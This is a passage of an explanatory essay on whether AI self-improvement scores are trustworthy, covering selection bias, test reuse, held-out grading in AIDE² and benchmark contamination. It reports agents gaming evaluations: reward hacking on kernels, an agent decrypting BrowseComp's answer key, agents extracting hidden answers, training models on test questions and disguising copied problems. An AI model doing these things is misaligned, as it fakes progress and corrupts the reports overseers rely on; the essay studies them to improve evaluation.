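Isolating a benchmark can't ensure that its scores measure what the designers intended. AI4AI-Bench is supposed to measure how well agents design training algorithms, but an agent can also score well by training for longer. On the Sokoban task, the original code trained for about 46 minutes of the 12 hours allowed, and the agents had instructions to make good use of the full time. Across the benchmark, 96% of the classified submissions changed how long the training ran or how often it saved the model. Submissions that left the learning method unchanged still averaged more than the baseline's 0.1. The evaluator measured their models correctly, but the score alone could not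 show whether a gain came from a better algorithm or a longer run.

The paper-review test in DGM-Hyperagents has a similar problem. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, while the best agents reached a median of 0.71 on papers that the system had never seen. An agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent could get roughly two-thirds of the improvement by learning the format and accepting nearly every paper.

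The correct answers in that test are conferences' actual decisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the system will learn whatever biases those decisions contain, and may make their effects worse. An agent with a perfect score would agree with past reviewers even when they were wrong.

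## How do researchers tell real improvement from a lucky or overfitted score?

The winning version's score tends to be too high, even when the benchmark is well isolated and no version cheats. Some versions score well by luck, and selecting the highest scores keeps many of them. If the process keeps using the same tasks, later versions can also overfit, improving on those tasks in ways that don't help with others.

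### The best of 80 equally good versions

Imagine 80 versions of a coding agent, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine generated in a run. Suppose that they are all equally good, and that each would solve 20% of tasks in the long run. If a version attempts n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

Suppose a system produces 80 versions of itself, each with a true success rate of 20%, and each version is tested once on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 5 points, so most versions will score between 15% and 25%, but the best of the 80 will score about 33%. Someone who looked only at that version would see a gain of 13 points when nothing had improved.

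| Tasks per version | Standard error | Average score of the best of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 points | 54% |
| 60 | 5 points | 33% |
| 200 | 3 points | 27% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and most of that gain is real, although a few points may be luck. The score came from 200 tasks. If 80 agents had all stayed at a true success rate of 20%, the best of them would have scored only about 27% on that many tasks by luck. With only 10 tasks, the best would have scored above 50%.

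The calculation assumes that the 80 scores are independent. In a real run, every version attempts the same tasks and a child shares most of its code with its parent, so the versions tend to fail on the same tasks. Their scores therefore differ less by chance, and luck usually raises the best score by less than the table suggests.

Real versions also differ in ability. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of a winner's lead is luck in that case. Let e be the standard error of each score, s the spread of true ability among the versions, and κ the average lead of the best of K random draws, measured in standard deviations. κ is about 1.03 for 4 versions, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. In the simplest case, with independent errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of

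κe² / √(s² + e²)

If each score has a standard error of 5 points and 80 versions are equally good, the top scorer will beat the average by about 12 points through luck alone. If the versions' true ability also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will lead by about 17 points, and half of that lead will reflect better ability.

### How large the bias is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the bias in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting customers' messages to a bank, and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them all on the same selection items, and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 items that played no part in selection.

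The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than true accuracy with 16 selection items, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256 items. On the banking task with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy stayed about the same. This evidence is unusually careful because Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the runs and repeated each setting eight times, but it comes from short text tasks rather than coding agents.

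The number of selection items sometimes affected the real gain as well as the reported one. On question classification, the smaller model's true accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 items and by 24.2 points with 256. On the mathematics problems, the larger set made no clear difference.

Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change can reduce the real improvement. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant improvement on 16 items, the true gain on question classification was 7.4 points smaller for one model and 12.3 points smaller for the other than without that requirement. More sophisticated rules did no better than accepting whatever scored higher. One possible reason is that the current version was usually selected partly because of a lucky score. A new version tested on the same items has to beat that inflated score, so the process is already stricter than it looks.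 Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but their experiments don't isolate it.

A separate audit did help. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items that had never influenced selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the gains people want to measure. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

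### Testing in stages

Testing every version on hundreds of tasks is expensive, so many systems give longer tests only to promising versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested versions on SWE-bench in stages of 10, 60 and 200 tasks, and a version had to score more than 40% to reach the last stage. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs.

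The threshold is hard to pass by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 80 such agents passes is below 1%.

The final score keeps some of the earlier luck, however, because the 200 tasks include the 60 used to select the agent for the longer test. If luck raised the agent's score on those 60 by 10 points, its overall score is still 3 points too high. Reporting the score on the other 140 tasks separately would remove this bias, but not the bias from picking the best agent at the last stage.

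Short early tests can also discard good agents. On Polyglot, an agent had to solve at least 5 of 10 tasks to advance to the longer test. An agent that can solve 30% of tasks, roughly what the best agent later achieved on the full benchmark, would pass only about 15% of the time. In DGM-Hyperagents, an agent that fails the first stage also scores zero on every task it didn't attempt.

### Why reusing the tasks makes it worse

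If researchers choose k versions before seeing any results, there is a simple limit on how misleading the scores can be. With n randomly drawn tasks, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every score lies within

√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the version's true success rate. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that a single score misses the truth by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). Multiplying this by k covers all the versions, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

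For 80 versions, 200 tasks and δ = 5%, the margin is 14 points. It is wide because the formula holds for any success rates, whether or not the scores are independent. Testing 8,000 versions instead of 80 raises the margin only to 18 points. The number of tasks matters more. Reducing the margin to 5 points for 80 versions would take about 1,600 tasks.

A self-modifying system violates the formula's assumption that the versions are chosen in advance. Version 50 exists because some earlier versions did well on these particular tasks, and different scores would have led to a different version 50. The formula counts only the version 50 that was produced, not the others that were possible.

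An extreme example shows how badly it can then fail. Take 200 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin flips, so nobody can expect to get more than half of new questions right. Someone submits 200 random answer sheets and sees their scores. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then submit a final sheet with the majority answer to each question. That sheet will get about 79% on these questions and 50% on new ones. For 201 sheets chosen in advance, the formula would allow an error of only 15 percentage points.

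Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. When all submissions are fixed in advance, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Selecting and recombining lucky versions of a self-modifying system can have a milder form of the same effect, even though such systems don't normally try to extract answers from their scores.

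### Revealing less about the test

One solution is to tell the system less about how it did. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst works freely on a set of training data but can consult the hidden holdout data only through this procedure:

1. The analyst submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a model.
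2. The procedure measures it on both the training data and the holdout data.
3. If the two results are close, it confirms that they agree and reveals nothing more.
4. If they differ, it returns a result with random noise added.

An analyst who isn't overfitting therefore learns very little about the holdout data and has little to overfit to. The number of queries the procedure can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst overfits fewer times than a limit that grows with the square of that size. Dwork and colleagues rely on an idea from privacy research, that no answer should depend much on any single item. Their guarantee also assumes that the items are independent draws from the same source, which is doubtful for a benchmark with many tasks from the same few software projects.

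Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, was designed for competitions and is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the best reported so far by a set step, and it rounds the reported score to a multiple of that step. If the step is 5 points and the best reported score is 40%, a version that scores 43% gets the answer 40%, and one that scores 47% gets 45%. The best reported score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions the system tries, so the system can't learn much about the individual tasks from the scores.

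The Ladder's largest error is on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n items, even when someone tries to exploit it. Blum and Hardt also tested it on real entries to a Kaggle competition. Little overfitting had occurred there, and the Ladder's ranking was close to the original.

The drawback is that small improvements go undetected. In AIDE², for example, the accepted changes raised the score by an average of about 0.01 each, and the final agent scored 0.778, so a 5-point step would have hidden most of these gains.

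*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) studies coding agents that are altered only by accepted changes. Capping the number of accepted changes therefore limits how many different agents the process can produce. The paper uses this to derive a bound on how much harm an accepted change can do and a way to calculate how many validation tasks are needed. The bound holds even when the same tasks are used repeatedly.

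The other solution is to use the final test only once. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lets its research agent change its hypotheses, code and data in response to a validation score. After the search, the researchers freeze the selected methods and evaluate them once on the final test. This requires no special mathematics, but each new round needs a fresh test.

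### What happened with ImageNet

The theory describes the worst case, and ordinary research has shown less overfitting than that. For years, researchers compared image-recognition models on the same test sets, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which gave them good reason to fear that much of the progress was overfitting.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked whether reusing test sets had led to overfitting by building new ones for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Every model scored lower on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that newer models still did better on the new test, even though they had more time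 to adapt to the old one. If overfitting from reuse had been the main problem, the newest models' scores should have dropped the most.

AI agents may overfit faster than human researchers did. ImageNet researchers mostly tried general ideas and saw overall scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a stress test in which research agents could inspect individual validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score. The agents found strategies that worked only on that validation set. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between these two cases. Its agents were not told to exploit the tests, but the model that proposed changes read detailed logs of particular failures.

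### AIDE²: three layers of scores

AIDE², which Weco AI published in September 2026, is one of the best examples of keeping these scores apart. The research agent that it rewrites works on other code, such as a program that trains a model or solves a scheduling problem. Srikanth and colleagues used three kinds of score:

- **A public signal.** While the research agent works on a task, it sees this score and uses it to decide what to try next.
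- **A private grade.** When the agent has finished, the system scores its solutions on data that the agent never saw. The average over all the tasks decides whether to keep a rewrite.
- **Four external benchmarks.** These had no influence on the run. The researchers used them to compare the resulting agents.

The private grade is hidden from the agent being tested, but the agent that does the rewriting sees it, along with the grades of all earlier versions. The grade is therefore a selection score and is subject to the biases described above, even though it comes from held-out data.

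The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites, so the process seems repeatable, although the main run may have gone better than a typical one.

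The private layer affected the outcome. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public signal, so a system that relied on that signal might have kept them.

Some rewrites may still have been accepted by luck. Srikanth and colleagues say that differences of 0.004 to 0.007 in the grade are small compared with the variation between runs, and the average accepted gain was only slightly larger. They also warn that one false acceptance can undermine the rest of a run, because every later rewrite builds on it.

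A more unusual reason for caution about the grade is that the agent's own code could change how the system scored it. One task's held-out scoring script counted all its test cases as failures if any one of them failed, and the final agent included a small patch that prevented this. The researchers present the patch as a good sign, since the agent repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but part of the rise in the grade may come from test cases that used to count as failures for every agent.

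The external benchmarks avoid these problems. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses real research code. WeatherBench 2 tests weather forecasting, which is unlike any of the selection tasks. The table gives the average scores with one standard error. Version 47 was the best agent at the halfway point, and version 85 was the final one.

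| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one. The gains on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are all more than three times their standard errors, and the weather result also shows an improvement. This is strong evidence that the run's gains extend beyond its own selection tasks.

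The final agent is far ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but the two are tied on FML-Bench, and the lead on MLE-Bench is only about as large as its standard error. The weather result comes from one task and three runs, and the human-built agent's results varied widely.

The second half of the run also achieved less than the first. The selection process kept finding versions with higher grades, but while version 85 beat version 47 on ALE-Bench, there was no clear difference on the other three external benchmarks.

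Everyone who wrote the paper works for Weco AI, which sells research agents of this kind, so they have an interest in a good result. But they published the standard errors and the weaker comparisons, and the human-built agent their system beat is Weco's own product.

### Other explanations for a higher score

A new version of an agent may score higher because it spends more. Srikanth and colleagues gave all the agents in each comparison the same limit, in dollars on most benchmarks and in steps on FML-Bench. Much of the final agent's advantage seems to come from using that budget better. It replaced the full history of past attempts with a short summary, which shortened its prompts and left more money for further attempts. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench, its prompts were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's.

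The saving is a real improvement, but a fairer comparison would also account for what else the money spent on self-modification could have bought. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares harness-rewriting systems with simpler methods, such as making many independent attempts or repeatedly revising one, under the same total budget. The aim is to distinguish a better harness, which would help on future tasks, from solutions the search happened to find for the test tasks. According to Hu and Tang's summary, the evolved harnesses did not consistently outperform the simpler methods.

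A higher score could also come from more cheating. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with KernelBench by comparing a kernel's speed on its own with its effect on training a model. They counted a result as reward hacking if less than half of the speedup remained in training, or if the kernel crashed there. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

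The direction is encouraging, since nothing in the grade rewarded honesty on kernels. But the test covered only 38 combinations of a kernel and a model, so the rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three cases, which could easily be chance. One possible cause of the fall is that the final agent adds a standing reminder to its prompts that a private test will score its solutions and that it should prefer robust approaches.

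### Does the improvement work with another model?

A gain is more useful if it helps any language model than if it depends on the quirks of one. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues took the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and replaced their language models. The first row for each benchmark shows the model used in the original run.

| Benchmark | Model inside the agent | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
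|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent carried over well, and its gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than in the original run. The starting agent did no better with the newer model than with the older one, which suggests that its crude tools limited both models.

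The Polyglot agent's improvements barely carried over to other models, and gains of just over one point could be noise. Both Claude models already did better with the starting harness than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so the run may mostly have found ways around weaknesses particular to o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these tests that the improvements generalise across models, which is fair for SWE-bench but goes further than the Polyglot results support.

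Transfer between programming languages was better. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as an agent evolved on all of them, and much better than the starting agent.

The results for AIDE² are also mixed. The final agent beat the starting one on ALE-Bench with all three models tested, but on MLE-Bench it made no measurable difference to the score of Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three on that benchmark. A better harness may matter less when the model inside it already performs well.

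### Does a system get better at improving itself?

It is harder to measure whether a self-modifying system has become better at making improvements than whether it has become better at its tasks. DGM-Hyperagents separates the two by giving each agent a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the code.

Zhang and colleagues measured the meta agent's skill by freezing it and letting it make 50 attempts to improve a task agent. They selected the best new task agent by its score on separate validation data, then calculated its gain in test score over the initial one. They applied agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The table shows the median of five runs.

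| What the researchers transferred | Gain in the new domain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. In earlier runs, it had added a record of which changes helped and a memory of its plans and mistakes, both useful in any field. This is probably the best evidence so far that a system can learn something general about improving itself.

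The contrast between 0.62 and 0.0 overstates the effect. The initial task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, a problem it also had with paper review. Some of the gain must come from fixing the format. The original meta agent usually failed to do even that in 50 attempts, so the transferred one was clearly more capable, but the result is weaker evidence of skill at grading mathematics.

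A longer experiment supports this more modest reading. When the meta agent could also keep improving, DGM-Hyperagents scored 0.610 after 200 iterations starting from the initial agent and 0.640 starting from a transferred one. The difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up the system's early progress without much effect on its final score.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test on AIDE². They had version 47 produce the rewrites, a job previously done by a human-built agent, and compared the two. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent. Version 47 was better at research tasks than the agent it came from, but it had no clear advantage at producing further improvements. With only three runs per agent, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

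### Moving gradually further from the training tasks

These transfer tests use different tasks and measures, so they are hard to compare. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests several systems on a common scale of five levels. Its tasks are text-based games, most of which can generate as many new instances as needed at a chosen difficulty. It groups the games by whether they mainly require exploration, reasoning or planning.

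The researchers tested three systems. ACE edits a playbook of advice, AHE edits the prompts, tools and harness, and HyperAgents can edit all of an agent's code. Each system practised on six games, giving 18 combinations. The highest level covers only eight combinations, all from HyperAgents.

| Level | What the test uses | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Instances the system has already practised on | 10 of 18 |
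| G1 | New instances of the same game and difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different main ability | 5 of 8 |

The systems usually improved on new instances of the game they had practised, so they weren't simply memorising. On a different game of the same kind, they were no more likely to improve than not. Transfer could also work in only one direction. Practising on a game called Hero helped all three systems with a version of Minesweeper, but practising on Minesweeper made all three slightly worse at Hero.

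The low figure for G0 is odd because a system that overfits should do best on instances it has already seen. In 8 of 18 combinations, the score on a replayed instance was lower than on the first attempt. Later changes may have undone earlier ones. The drops may also be noise, because two of the games used only five fixed evaluation tasks each and the published scores have no error bars.

The choice of measure affects the picture too. Xu and colleagues report gains as a share of the room left for improvement:

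(final score − initial score) / (reference score − initial score)

This formula makes scores comparable across games with different scales, but it exaggerates small changes when a system starts close to the reference score. On one game, AHE's score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which the formula converts to a loss of 179%.

Systems can also rank differently by final score than by gain. On harder instances of a farming game, AHE finished with 1.069 and HyperAgents with 0.942. But HyperAgents had improved from 0.857, while AHE had started at 1.073 and gained nothing from its practice.

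Another comparison shows overfitting directly. HyperAgents practised a combat game either on a single fixed instance or on random instances of the same difficulty. On new instances, it scored 0.772 after fixed practice and 1.433 after varied practice, up from 0.597 at the start. On harder instances, it scored 0.507 after fixed practice and 1.314 after varied practice. On new instances of Hero at the same difficulty, however, fixed practice led to a slightly higher score than varied practice, 0.100 compared with 0.085.

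## How do a benchmark's answers reach the system being tested?

Contamination occurs when benchmark tasks or answers reach a system before or during the test. It can inflate a score on the first attempt, whereas overfitting builds up over many rounds of selection on the same tasks. Locking the benchmark in a separate container doesn't rule out contamination, because copies often exist elsewhere.

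### Answers in the training data

Language models first learn from huge collections of web text, a stage called pretraining, and any public benchmark may be in that text. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its bug reports, human-written fixes and release notes were all online before the benchmark existed.

Anthropic found a clear example of answers reaching a model through its training data when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model had to write a probability as a fraction in lowest terms, then add the top and bottom numbers. Its working ended with 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it then gave the correct answer, 237. The working subtracted the empty set twice by mistake, so it can hardly have led to 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. The company had filtered its training data to remove benchmark material,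 but rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by AI models had all got through.

Benchmark answers can also reach a system through AI-written training data. A model that has memorised part of a benchmark can reproduce it in the practice problems or worked solutions it writes, and a second model trained on these may learn the answers without training on the benchmark itself. Self-play could leak answers in the same way. A proposer that has to write difficult but solvable problems might reproduce ones it has memorised, and a gate that checks only whether a task is valid would let them through.

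### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with web access can come across a benchmark's answers online during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of medical questions to measure how often this happened to Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches the web over many steps. The third column of the table shows how often the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

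| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical subset) | 149 | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Opening a page that contained the answer greatly improved the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time when it opened the page and 79% of the time one step later. Pages that contained the question without the answer had no consistent effect.

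However, most of the benefit of searching seems to have been legitimate. Search added 12 points on MedXpertQA, where the agent found only 1% of the answers. On MedMCQA, the worst case, excluding the questions with exposed answers would lower the score with search from about 87% to about 85%.

Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at about 4 points, on Humanity's Last Exam. That looks too high. The figure matches the difference between the overall score and the score on questions whose search results included no suspicious sites, and those questions may have been harder. The agent found the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. That count may be low, though, because the detector missed about one in six exposed answers when the researchers checked it against human judgments on Medbullets.

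A high leak rate can inflate a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score rose only from 97% with search off to 99% with search on. Another commercial agent, Valyu, found none of the MedQA answers, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Valyu's leak rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed papers.

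An agent may also look for the answers on purpose. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, reports that the model detected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. Encrypting the answers makes a model less likely to pick them up by accident, but it protects less well against an agent that recognises the test and can write code.

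Leaked answers had little effect on the published scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a better detection method found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run, which the original method had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked together, the better method flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight of them.

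### Answers left in the test environment

A system can find a benchmark's answers without internet access if they are already in the test environment. A SWE-bench task starts with a copy of a software project, which normally includes a history of every change. If the history continues past the date of the bug report, it contains the human fix. The research group Epoch AI deletes all later history and blocks network access when it runs the benchmark, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

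The answers may also be stored near the system being tested but separated from it. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours to build a second agent around a fixed language model. The tasks covered mathematics, science, programming and command-line work. Agents could test their work on practice tasks, but the answers to both the practice and final tasks were in another container. An AI auditor then checked each run for cheating.

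The auditor flagged 5 of the 117 runs. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tried to extract the correct answers. None of the flagged runs gained a higher final score by cheating, and at least three scored well below the same agent's other runs. In mathematics, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 2% in its flagged run and 25% and 38% in its other two.

Lu and colleagues also tried to provoke cheating to test the auditor. When they told agents to look for weaknesses in the evaluation, the agents nearly always refused. They then set the normal task but withheld the key that the second agent needed to call its language model, and agents broke the rules in seven of eight runs. The experiment was small and the situation extreme, but the result suggests that an agent that refuses to cheat on request may still cheat when it has no honest way to succeed. A self-improvement process could create similar pressure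 by accident if progress stalls and only a higher score counts.

### Agents that train a model on the test

A system that chooses its own training data can also train on the test itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve a small language model's score on one benchmark. It used four models and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agents could search the web for data and choose any training method. The rules forbade them to train on test data, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. An AI judge looked for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

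Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their own developers had trained averaged 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 also had the most contamination flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In a wider audit that included more agents, the judge raised 23 flags against five of them. The contamination took four forms:

- The agent trained the model directly on the test questions. This was the most common form.
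- It copied test questions into data that it described as synthetic.
- It studied how the test worked or which questions the model failed, then wrote training data to match.
- It used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test.

Some of this may have been accidental. An agent could easily use the public dataset without knowing where its problems came from. The function-calling benchmark was also available online with a section named "train" that contained test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise this. Other cases are harder to explain as accidents. One agent left a comment in its code saying it was repeating the data to overfit to the benchmark, and another altered copied problems in a way that disguised them.

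The agents generally knew the rules and often repeated them correctly. In one long run, an agent noted that it was not allowed to use an outside model to generate training data, then used one about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see. The same could easily happen in a self-improvement run that lasts days.

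The evidence that more capable agents generally break the rules more is thin. Rank and colleagues see a link because the best agent was also the worst offender. But the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no contamination flags, while two weaker agents, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, had several between them.

This channel matters most for systems that choose their own training data, because they may collect new data after developers have done the usual filtering. If such a system searches for the data that most raises its score, the test questions are likely to be the best it can find. Selection then favours a version that has trained on the test, and its descendants may inherit the weights. Unlike contamination from pretraining, which stays the same across versions, this contamination can grow and look just like learning.

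PostTrainBench also let agents evaluate their models on the target benchmark as they worked. Peng and colleagues list it as having no isolation between practice and test data. Selecting models by their benchmark scores may therefore have somewhat inflated the results of even unflagged runs.

Agents have improved at this work since March. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, GPT-5.6 Sol trained one of the four models to an average of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for its developer's version. On function calling, the agent's model beat the developer's version, 93.5% to 84.0%. An agent can get such a result honestly by training for one narrow skill, as Rank and colleagues point out about similar results, but training on the test could also produce it, and readers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

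Researchers have also begun to train agents for this job. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many model-training tasks and record agents' attempts at them, so that a model can learn from the records. If some runs succeeded because of undetected contamination, the model could learn to contaminate as well.

### Ways to detect contamination, and what they miss

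The most direct method is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tasks, it compared runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and removed any document with more than 40% overlap. Light rewording defeats this check, because changing every twentieth token in a 100-token question breaks all 81 of its runs. Outsiders can't use the method without access to the training data.

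A canary string is a distinctive sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search for it and discard every document that contains it, however the questions are worded. This works only if the string stays with the questions, and a forum post that quotes one of them will probably leave it out. Models' answers don't contain it either, so Anthropic suggests that people who publish them add canary strings.

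Researchers can also test the model's memory by asking it to complete a test item. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of each task, with up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description.

Some of the examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 produced the right two-line fix for a login bug, but a good programmer might have guessed it, because the hint said that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and reproduced the new username rule and the line numbers of the change, which nobody could have guessed.

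A model that fails this kind of test may still have been trained on the answers. It may have learned something useful from a fix without being able to recite it, or it might have recited the fix if given a different prompt.

A related method looks for signs of memorisation in the model's solutions. *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an AI auditor that estimated the probability that each solution was memorised. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from every model's score. With a cut-off of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was about 13 points (93.9% to 80.8%), according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion. Recognisable memorisation therefore explains only a small part of the lead,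 but the auditor would have trouble spotting a remembered idea in freshly written code.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ends. A lower score on the new tasks may indicate contamination, or the new tasks may just be harder. A second model whose training ended before either set appeared can help to separate these explanations:

estimated inflation = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

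A is the model suspected of contamination and B is the earlier one. If A scores 80% on the old tasks and 65% on the new ones, while B scores 50% and 42%, then 8 of A's 15 lost points probably reflect harder tasks and the other 7 may reflect contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger. A model's stated cut-off date can also be misleading if its developers added newer data in a later stage of training. The method does not show whether an agent found answers during the test.

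The last method is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several models did clearly worse on the new set, GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

Anthropic made a similar comparison for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. In *Section 6* of the same notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the model scores 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the new ones, and the other models also did better on the new ones. These results are evidence against heavy memorisation, but the new questions may have been slightly easier, which would hide a small amount of it. Anthropic left another image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the system card because many of its images were in the training data and equivalent questions were difficult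 to make.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and had many faulty tasks. OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 of its tasks, with three developers per task, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began routinely reporting their scores on it. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

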